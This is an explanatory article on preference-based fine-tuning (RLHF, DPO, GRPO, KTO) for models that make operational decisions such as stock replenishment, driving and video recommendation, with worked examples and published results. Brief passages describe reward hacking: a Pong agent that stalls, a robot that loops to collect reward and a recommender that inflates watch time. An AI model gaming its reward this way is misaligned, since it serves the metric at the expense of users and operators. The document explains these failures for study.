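# Preference-based fine-tuning for models whose outputs are operational decisions

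## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what changes when the output is an action?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods that adjust a machine-learning model after its main training. A label source (a person, a rule, a measurement or another model) determines which of two outputs for the same situation counts as better. The two outputs and their label form a preference pair, and training on many pairs makes outputs like the better ones more likely. The methods became well known through chatbots, where people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Engineers now also apply them to models that rank feeds, steer vehicles, move robot arms, set controllers and forecast the demand that purchase orders are based on.

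Suppose a shop manager asks a chatbot how many cases of bottled water to order. The manager reads the answer, perhaps notices that it ignores next week's holiday, and orders a different amount. An automated replenishment system places the order without anyone reading the number first, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the shipment arrives.

Large retailers already use models to make decisions of this kind. *TimeHF* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a forecasting model fine-tuned with a form of preference learning handles automated replenishment for over 20,000 products at the Chinese retailer JD.com. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's daily operations involve more than 100 million forecast outputs, far too many for staff to check. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that its algorithm managed replenishment for every product on Alibaba's business-to-consumer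 platform as of October 2025, though it learned by reinforcement learning without preference pairs.

An output is an operational decision when software, a machine or an organisation carries it out without a person first reading and judging it. A forecast that goes straight into an ordering system is an operational decision, but the same forecast is advice if a planner studies it before ordering.

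### Early work on learning from comparisons

Researchers applied learning from comparisons to actions years before anyone applied it to a large language model. By about 2011 they were using human ratings and rankings to train small systems by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 700 such choices per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers saw no obvious reward formula, from 900 choices gathered in under an hour.

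The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The early clips did not cover the situations the agent reached once it became more skilled.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of a language model's writing, while summarisation took 60,000. In 71% of cases, labellers preferred summaries of Reddit posts from the model trained with continuing feedback to those from the model trained only on early labels, though for style the two did equally well. Engineers who now fine-tune driving models on preferences are partly returning to the field's original problem of training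 models to act, although the early models acted in simulators, where a fall did no harm.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

A shop might have three choices: order no bottled water, 100 cases or 300 cases. The situation, x, is everything the model receives as input, here stock on hand, recent sales and the calendar. The model is called a policy because it gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. We write π(a|x) for the probability of action a under the policy in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally starts with a model that has already learned by imitating good examples. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, and training discourages the policy from moving away from it. We write ρ(a|x) for the reference model's probabilities.

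Next come the comparisons. For a situation x the label source receives two actions and marks one as better. To turn these marks into a score, nearly all the methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward r(x,a) for every action and sets the probability that a beats b at

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

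If two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess's Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula implies that labellers almost never err when the difference in reward is large. People do make mistakes in such cases, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a label is random.

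The reward model is a second model, trained to score outputs so that its scores reproduce the labels. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) over all pairs in which a was the chosen action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding ten points to the score of every action in a given situation leaves the predicted labels unchanged. A preference pair therefore doesn't show whether the chosen action was good or only less bad than the alternative.

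In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. The objective is to maximise, on average over situations,

expected r(x,a) − β · KL(π‖ρ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)) over actions drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty, including that it preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained only on outputs resembling the reference model's, so outside that range a high score may be meaningless, which is one way reward hacking arises. This step usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

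The objective has an exact solution:

π(a|x) = ρ(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this distribution into the objective. The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. Only the second part depends on the policy, and it vanishes when the two coincide.

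Suppose the reward model gives the three orders in the shop scores of 0, 2 and −1. The best policy then depends heavily on β:

| Order | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 100 cases | 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 300 cases | −1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The labels hardly change the policy when β is large, but when β is small the policy puts nearly all its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest. Any error in the scores then directly affects the orders.

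### Direct preference optimization

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is slow and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the exact solution makes it possible to skip both. Solve it for the reward:

r(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both actions in a pair share the same x, so the Z terms cancel. The table shows this at β = 1. The best policy multiplies the probability of 100 cases by 3.65 and that of 300 cases by 0.18. The logarithms of those two numbers differ by 3, which is the gap between the rewards.

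Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. With a the chosen action and b the rejected one, it is

loss = −log σ( β log(π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/ρ(b|x)) ).

Suppose a label marks 100 cases as better than 300 and β is 0.1. Partway through training, the policy gives 100 cases a probability of 0.30, which is 1.5 times the reference's 0.20, and gives 300 cases 0.20, which is half the reference's 0.40. The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.405 and −0.693, and they differ by 1.099. Multiplying by β gives 0.110, σ(0.110) is 0.527, and the loss is −log 0.527, or about 0.64. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen action and lowers that of the rejected one, and the changes are larger for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

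The loss is still 0.64 after such a large shift in the orders because, at β = 0.1, the formula predicts the label with 90% confidence only when the chosen ratio is about 3.5 billion times the rejected ratio. A model that writes long texts can reach that through small changes to the probabilities of hundreds of words. With a menu of three orders, the chosen order's probability can rise at most fivefold, from 0.20 to 1, so the rejected order's probability would have to fall almost to zero. Values of β that work for chatbots therefore don't indicate which values will work for a model with only a few actions.

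Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on text, with models of up to six billion parameters. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Many decision models do not produce the probabilities that these formulas require. A forecasting model typically outputs a single number for each future day, so there is no probability ratio or KL divergence to compute. Qi and colleagues therefore treat each forecast as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of one. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so staying close to the reference model amounts to keeping the new forecasts close to the old ones.

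### Groups of outputs and single labels

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no pairs. GRPO also drops the additional model, about as large as the policy, that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. For each question, the policy produces a group of outputs, and a reward model or a rule scores them all. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four candidate orders score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last order more likely and the first less likely, while a KL term in the loss keeps the policy near the reference. The DeepSeekMath experiments sampled 64 outputs per question. Scoring that many takes little compute when it only means checking arithmetic, but stock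 orders require a simulator that can score 64 orders for the same morning.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs only one output per situation, labeled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss is λ(1 − σ(β(s − z))) for a good output and λ(1 − σ(β(z − s))) for a bad one, where s is log(π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)) and z is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference policy. The weight λ can differ between good and bad outputs. On language tasks, KTO matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one test it still did so after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

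KTO is an obvious candidate for operational records because they usually hold one action per situation and a note of whether it went well. The relative weight of good and bad examples matters more there than in a chat. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally found it best to give good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, but they suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding bad outputs is the main concern. KTO also largely ignores examples that are very hard for the current policy to fit. This helps if those examples are mislabelled, but if they are rare, serious failures, the model learns little from the cases that matter most to an operator.

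### What an action changes

Most RLHF for language models treats the task as a contextual bandit, in which the model gives one output, receives one reward, and then faces a new prompt that its output did not affect. A chatbot does build its answer token by token, but *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha et al., 2025) notes that the next state is simply the text so far plus the new token. Treating the whole answer as one action therefore loses little. By contrast, an inventory order changes tomorrow's stock, and so do customers, whom the policy does not control.

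*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's derivation holds only for a single step. Over a sequence, the two courses of action pass through different situations, each with its own Z, so the Z terms no longer cancel. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as a kind of value function, roughly the reward expected from situation x under the reference model. When two chat replies answer the same prompt, this value is the same for both and can be ignored. In stock control, it is the value of tomorrow's stock, which depends on today's order.

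One solution is to treat a whole sequence of actions as a single output, so that Z depends only on the starting point and cancels again. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes this approach and its drawback, which is that one label covers the entire sequence, making it hard to identify during training which steps caused the success or failure. If Tuesday's order made up for a foolish one on Monday, a good result reinforces both. Shi and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, which makes Z a single constant again, and they correct for sequences of unequal length. Their loss gives early actions more weight. Over five steps with a discount factor of 0.9, the first action has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 0.16. This makes sense where small early errors lead a system into situations its training data didn't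 cover, causing further errors. But the tests used text simulations of shopping, school science and household chores, and the researchers concede that in changing multi-step environments no such loss can optimise the objective exactly in every case.

An action may also be irreversible. A reader can disregard a bad answer, but a company may be unable to recall goods that have left the supplier. The RLHF objective doesn't account for this difference, since it maximises average reward and measures departures from the reference model in probability, not in money or damage. Suppose the reference model places a ruinous order once in a thousand decisions, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The KL divergence for this change is about 0.014, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is roughly a thousandth of a reward point. The penalty that keeps a chatbot's prose coherent would therefore barely discourage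 the change, so protection has to come from the reward itself or from limits outside the model.

The results of an operational decision also arrive late, whereas a labeller can judge a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a cycle in the Alibaba deployment in which the system orders every P days and the goods arrive L days later. If P is 7 and L is 14, the system places a second order before the first delivery and a third on the day it arrives. If the shelf then runs empty, several decisions and two weeks of customer demand have contributed. Each trained policy in this deployment runs until the next retraining, so the last orders it places arrive after it has been replaced.

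Operational decisions also affect people who had no part in the labelling. With a chatbot, the labeller at least stands in for the reader, who bears most of the consequences. But an order for stock affects suppliers, warehouse workers and shoppers. *ORPR* (2025), a paper on another replenishment model at JD.com, mentions more than 1,500 warehouses and agreements with tens of thousands of vendors. The reward model learns what the label source marked as better, so it reflects a vendor's losses only if that source took them into account.

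Finally, engineers can rarely try two actions from the same state. A chatbot can answer one prompt twice for a fraction of a cent, which provides the shared starting point that DPO's cancellation depends on, but a shop cannot order both 100 and 300 cases on the same Monday and compare the results. Christiano and colleagues had this problem even in simulation. They did not assume that they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so their paired clips generally began from different ones. They acknowledged that this makes comparisons harder to interpret, since a clip may win because the robot was already upright when it began. Their method still worked because it could average over hundreds or thousands of comparisons that were easy to collect. Outside a simulator, engineers have to build the second half of the pair some other way, for instance by simulating an order that nobody placed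 or by scoring two old forecasts against the same recorded sales.

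## Whose preference is being learned, and about what?

Preference-based training can use labels from any source. A viewer's click, a safety driver's takeover and a calculation of forecast error all enter the loss in the same form. Two teams can therefore run identical code on labels from different sources and end up with models that serve different people.

Label sources for operational decisions fall into seven kinds:

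| Label source | Example | What "aligned" can then mean | Who or what is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated judgement of the person affected | A viewer rates one video above another | The system does what that person approves of when asked | People who never answer, and bystanders |
| That person's behaviour | A viewer clicks one video and skips another | The system picks what that person will act on | The person's reasons, and anyone whose behaviour goes unrecorded |
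| Judgement of an expert or operator | A driving instructor picks the better of two manoeuvres | The system meets a professional standard as that expert reads it | Passengers, pedestrians and experts who disagree |
| An operator's intervention | A safety driver takes the wheel | The system avoids whatever makes the operator step in | Harm from faults the operator misses or tolerates |
| A measured outcome | One forecast comes closer to actual sales | The system does well on the measured quantity | Anyone whose losses the measurement omits |
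| A rule or metric | A program penalises crossing a solid line | The output complies with what someone wrote down | Cases the writers did not foresee, and people with no say in the rule |
| Another model's verdict | A language model picks the better of two plans | The system agrees with the judging model | Anyone whose views the judge never learned |

A label based on a measured outcome has to wait for that outcome, whereas a rule or metric can label an output immediately. Nobody knows which of two sales forecasts was closer until the sales are in, but a program can check whether a planned path crosses a solid lane line before the car moves. A judging model has its own label sources, so anyone using its labels also has to ask who trained it.

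A claim that a model is "aligned" should specify what it is aligned with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 research papers and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

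### Two videos and one slot

Suppose a feed has one free slot and two candidates for it. Video A shows two neighbours quarrelling for three minutes, and video B is a twenty-minute guide to mending a leaking tap. With invented numbers, five label sources might compare them like this:

| Label source | Video A | Video B | Marked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 showings | 80 | 30 | A |
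| Survey rating straight after watching, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.4 | B |
| Advertiser's revenue per 1,000 showings | $4.00 | $3.00 | A |
| Platform rule against filming people without consent | Breaks it | Complies | B |
| The same users a month later | Forgotten | The repair has failed | A |

Each of these labels depends on choices it doesn't record. The advertiser earns 5 cents from each viewer of A and 10 cents from each viewer of B, so counting revenue per viewer instead of per showing would reverse the result. The survey rating for B comes from the 30 people who clicked, most of whom presumably had a leaking tap, so we learn little from it about the other 970. A month later, users whose kitchens flooded would pick A over B, but they would rather have seen neither, which a preference pair can't record.

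If an engineer pools the five labels, A wins three of the five comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that 60% win rate into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The resulting model encodes a mild preference for A, which describes none of the five sources.

When groups contribute unequal numbers of labels, pooling them can leave a minority's preferences with no effect on the learned ranking. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, a single reward model fitted to unlimited data ranks all options exactly as that group does. With two options, the threshold is half. With ten, it can be as high as 90% if the groups disagree about two options that the dominant group ranks next to each other, but it is at most 60% if the dominant group ranks at least five other options between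 the two in every disputed pair.

They also trained reward models on simulated users, with the majority contributing ten times as much data as the rest. In one task, most users wanted a robot to stand still and the rest wanted it to run, but all of them wanted it to stay out of forbidden areas. The learned reward reliably scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it scored the majority's preferred behaviour too highly. Pooled labels can thus preserve preferences that everyone shares, which is somewhat reassuring when those preferences concern safety.

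### Clicks and answers as evidence

A click is a revealed preference, while a survey rating is a stated one. Revealed preference is a concept from economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that rational choice theory assumes people choose whatever maximises their expected utility, where utility is a number for how much they want each outcome. An observer can then infer what people want from what they choose. Machine-learning researchers usually soften this assumption by making the probability of a choice proportional to exp(k × its expected utility). At k = 0 people choose at random, and as k grows they nearly always choose the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

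The softened version still treats mistakes as random noise, but real mistakes follow patterns. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they misjudge small probabilities. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may want the videos more than sleep, or may want sleep more and choose badly, and the clicks are the same either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour therefore needs assumptions about human error from another source.

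Asking people directly removes some of this ambiguity, but their answers depend on when they are asked, as the user with the failed repair shows. People also adjust their wants to what is on offer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that neither values nor preferences are necessarily stable or easy to elicit. Designers who train recommenders on user questionnaires have to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

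The wording of the question also determines what the answer is about. Labellers usually give what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, such as how well a robot achieves its goal. This differs from a welfare preference, which concerns what would be good for the labeller, and from an all-things-considered preference, which includes moral and legal concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, which would tell a developer what users would enjoy but not whether to build the model, because the question didn't ask about the effect on writers.

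### What a smaller error can teach

Many preference pairs for forecasting models involve no human judge. In these pairs, forecast a is labeled better than forecast b exactly when e(a, y) < e(b, y), where y is the actual demand and e(a, y) is the error of forecast a.

Suppose a reward r(x, a, y) reproduces all these labels, ties included. For any given situation and outcome, r must then rank the forecasts from the smallest error to the largest. It follows that

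r(x, a, y) = g(−e(a, y))

for some increasing function g, which may differ between situations and outcomes. A million pairs can recover at most this ranking, and the engineers had already fixed it when they chose e.

A model has to forecast before anyone knows y, so the label for the same two forecasts can vary from day to day. What the reward model can learn is the probability that a will have the smaller error:

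P(a beats b | x) = P(e(a, y) < e(b, y) | x).

This depends only on e and on how demand behaves. Here demand is only the quantity to predict, although it reflects what customers want to buy. The labels contain no information about how much anyone minds an empty shelf or a spoiled pallet.

The labels can contain even less information than the error measure. Suppose demand is 100 cases on nine days out of ten and 200 on the tenth. A forecast of 100 beats a forecast of 110 on nine days, so the labels strongly favour it, even though its mean squared error is higher (1,000 against 900). This happens because the labels record which forecast was closer each day but not by how much. For a single day's demand, absolute and squared error produce identical labels, since squaring never changes which of two distances is smaller.

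A human value can enter through the choice of the error measure e. If demand is 100, a forecast of 90 has a smaller error than one of 120. But if a manager decides that each missing case should count three times as much as each surplus case, the forecast of 90 scores 30 and the forecast of 120 scores 20, so 120 becomes the preferred forecast. That preference comes from whoever chose the factor of three. Similarly, the preferences in the forecast pairs used at JD.com come from whoever chose the error measure, to the extent that error alone decides their labels.

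Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tune financial forecasters and describe the work as extending alignment from language models to time series. Their reward is 2·exp(−MSE) − 1, where MSE is the mean squared error, and they count it as an advantage that this "completely removes the human operator". Cutting the error from 1 to 0 adds 1.26 to the reward, while cutting it from 5 to 4 adds only 0.02, so training gives the most weight to improving forecasts that are already good. But for any given outcome, the reward still ranks forecasts by squared error. Their general formula allows a further penalty, which could express a limit on risk, but the reward they used omits it, so "aligned" here means more accurate. Fine-tuning did improve performance.

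### What people express when they compare behaviour

A human labeller makes it possible again to learn something new, but researchers disagree about what a comparison between two clips of behaviour expresses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead prefer the clip that comes closer to the best possible behaviour, as measured by regret.

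Write V*(s) for the total reward that an ideal policy would expect from state s onwards. Where actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (rewards during the clip + V*(end)).

A robot that loses one point per step and stands five steps from its goal starts with a value of −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it collects −2 and ends at a value of −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it also collects −2 but ends at a value of −7, so its regret is 4. Partial return treats the two clips as equally good. Under the regret model, a labeller has a σ(4), or 98%, chance of preferring the clip in which the robot moves towards its goal.

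The difference can matter for safety. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In one, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward during the clip, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

The two models also treat luck differently. When results are uncertain, regret becomes the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s,a) over the steps, where Q*(s,a) is the expected total from taking action a and acting ideally afterwards. A reckless order for 300 cases therefore counts as a bad decision even if an unexpected heatwave lets the shop sell them all.

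Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover the best policies, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes are not. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 or winning some amount. The risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. But a labeller who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win is 9 or 11, so the labels don't determine which action is better. Random labelling errors help here, because their frequency indicates how large the differences between outcomes are.

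Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, which causes another problem when a task can end early. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy reaches the goal quickly. Changing it to +1 would leave the partial-return labels for clips of equal length unchanged, but the best policy would then avoid the goal forever.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, while guessing gives 0.69.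 The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the subject's actual answer, and the partial-return model about 54%.

That gap is small. Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where subjects still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training set held only about 18 to 90 comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, the subjects knew the exact payoffs and the game had no chance events, so the study does not show how people judge luck. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise good behaviour, which is doubtful when an untrained person compares two settings of an industrial controller.

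Most software still assumes that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually judge by regret, such software learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others. Treating it as a reward is harmless if the estimate is exact, since the best policy stays the same. But real estimates have errors, and the best action in some state may score slightly above zero. If a robot can earn 0.1 points a step by moving back and forth between two positions, it earns 10 points in a hundred steps, and a policy that maximises the total may never finish its task. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest learned score in each state.

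The labelling procedure can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes. In *Models of human preference*, Knox and colleagues suspected that people can do either, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by training subjects or showing them additional information. Changes in the value of the situation affected the choices of subjects steered towards regret, independently of partial return, and had significantly less influence on subjects steered towards partial return. A team that collects comparisons should therefore tell its labellers whether to judge the decision or the result, and use the matching formula.

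### Should a system follow preferences or the norms of its role?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that each AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

On one view, people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a preference is evidence of those reasons and values. Labelling already works this way. When a company asks labellers whether an answer is harmless, their choices help the model learn an approximation of that standard. Preferences also change, sometimes through learning and sometimes under oppressive or addictive conditions, and a system that optimises current preferences may push them in directions nobody would endorse. Adding up many people's labels can also produce injustice. If most labellers overlook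 a form of discrimination, the model will too. The proposed alternative is to agree on limited requirements for each kind of system, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries, so their argument allows one for much of what operational models do. Stock replenishment looks like such a setting to the retailer, but not to a supplier who has hired staff to fill an order that the model then cancels. A role-based standard might require a week's notice of cancellations, even if the reward model scores shorter notice higher.

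People may fail to agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that systems could follow norms people would hypothetically accept, and that disagreement does little harm where a system hardly affects outsiders. Where it does affect them, they expect people can at least agree on minimum safety standards, which is easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible consequences. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the weakest part of this answer, because somebody has to guess what everyone would accept, and in practice that is likely to be the company operating the system.

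The best reply comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who defends preferences as the target, though he was answering a different critic. Gardels had argued in *Human-Compatible AI* that no single set of values suits all peoples, and he printed Russell's response. Russell uses "preferences" technically, to cover the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", so a wish that drivers obey the law or that suppliers get fair treatment is itself a preference. He thinks it is a mistake to put values into machines, because getting them exactly right is so difficult. He would instead have a machine learn a separate predictive model for each person and account for the uncertainty in its predictions. When people's wishes conflict, someone must make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or a company. A negotiated standard is also a trade-off, and it favours whoever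 took part in the negotiation.

Russell's defence does not fully cover current practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, one of his three founding principles is that the machine should be uncertain about what people want, because this gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Standard RLHF, by contrast, treats the reward model's scores as correct. Russell also argues that feeds that maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable, and he lists conflicting and changing preferences among the open problems.

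Both sides treat a label as evidence and reject the click as a goal. They differ over how to settle conflicts between people, and the better answer seems to depend on the decision. Norms work better for driving, where a detailed code already protects pedestrians who never labelled anything. A model of one viewer's preferences makes more sense for choosing that viewer's next film. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a proposal that combines the two, "personalisation within bounds", in which people adapt a model to their liking as long as it respects certain community rules. Stock ordering is harder to classify. Contracts give suppliers some protection, but warehouse workers and shoppers usually have neither a negotiated standard nor labels of their own in the training data, so the retailer decides for them through its cost weights.

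## What happens when a recommender treats clicks and watch time as preferences?

Feeds make operational decisions on a huge scale, choosing the next video and playing it without anyone reviewing the choice. They learn mostly from revealed preferences, because every video shown produces a record of clicks and watch time, while surveys take up people's time. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users, has published detailed results from training a feed this way, including several failures.

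### How a model can generate a video

In Kuaishou's older system, some models retrieve candidates from billions of videos, then others rank those candidates. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team, describes a single model that generates its recommendation directly, much as a language model generates words.

To make this possible, the engineers give every video a short name made of tokens, the units a language model works with. They convert the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames into a list of numbers, then adjust the lists so that videos with similar audiences have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into 8,192 groups, and the group's number becomes the video's first token. The engineers then subtract the group's centre from each video's numbers and cluster the remainders to get the second token, and repeat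 the process for the third. The first token indicates a broad category, and the other two narrow it down.

The model predicts these tokens one at a time. If it gives the first a probability of 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.05, the video's probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001. This is the π(a|x) that RLHF, DPO and GRPO all need, so methods built for language models carry over with few changes.

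The model first learns to predict the videos that users saw in the past. The older system chose those videos, so a model trained only this way could do little more than imitate that system. The engineers therefore added reinforcement learning.

### The P-Score

The reward is a number called the P-Score, short for preference score. A neural network predicts it from a user's history and a candidate video, using records of whether the user clicked, watched for a long time, liked, commented and so on. Each behaviour k has a weight w_k, and the network minimises

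Σ w_k · (−y_k log p − (1 − y_k) log(1 − p)),

where y_k is 1 if the user did k and 0 otherwise, and p is the P-Score.

The engineers present the P-Score as a personalised replacement for the usual practice of adding up predicted behaviours with hand-tuned weights. But the loss has a simple minimum. If q_k is the probability that this user does k with this video, setting the derivative to zero gives

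p = Σ w_k q_k / Σ w_k.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the P-Score is a weighted average of predicted behaviours, with the same weights for everyone. The score still differs between people, since someone who often comments has a higher probability of commenting. But the weights determine how much a comment counts relative to a long view. Engineers, not users, choose these weights, adjusting them by hand until the score predicts all the behaviours better.

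For reinforcement learning, the system randomly selects 1% of users and generates 512 candidate videos for each. The P-Score network rates the candidates, and a variant of GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most of these candidates are never shown to the user, so the reward is a prediction of how the user would have behaved.

OneRec's variant of GRPO fixes an instability in the original algorithm, whose updates depend on the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. GRPO limits this ratio for outputs that scored above average, but for those below average it can grow without limit and produce very large updates. The OneRec engineers cap the ratio for below-average outputs too, slightly above the usual limit. They also drop the KL penalty, because the model keeps training to imitate recent viewing during reinforcement learning, which keeps it stable. Even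 this imitation training favours watch time, since the engineers discard the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time.

### More watch time, fewer videos

To study reinforcement learning in isolation, the engineers replaced the P-Score with a single quantity, the predicted probability that a user will view the video. They then ran A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to different versions of a system. The table shows the changes against Kuaishou's older system, depending on how many candidates the model generated for each request:

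| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the gain in watch time and more than doubled the loss in videos viewed. By these figures, the average view lasted about 14% longer than under the older system, compared with 6% longer before reinforcement learning. The engineers concede that the reward can raise viewing time without making the recommendations good.

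The pattern reversed at 512 candidates, where reinforcement learning slightly reduced watch time and recovered some of the lost views. With that many candidates, even the model without reinforcement learning lost more than 15% of views, so generating more candidates had much the same effect as training on the reward. A likely reason is that the system also uses predicted behaviour to choose among the candidates, so a longer list gives it more chances to find a video with an extreme score.

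A user who watches a twenty-minute guide to mending a tap and then closes the app may be better off than one who flicks through forty clips, so fewer, longer views aren't necessarily worse. But the clicks and watch time would be the same if the user had sat through a twenty-minute quarrel between neighbours instead.

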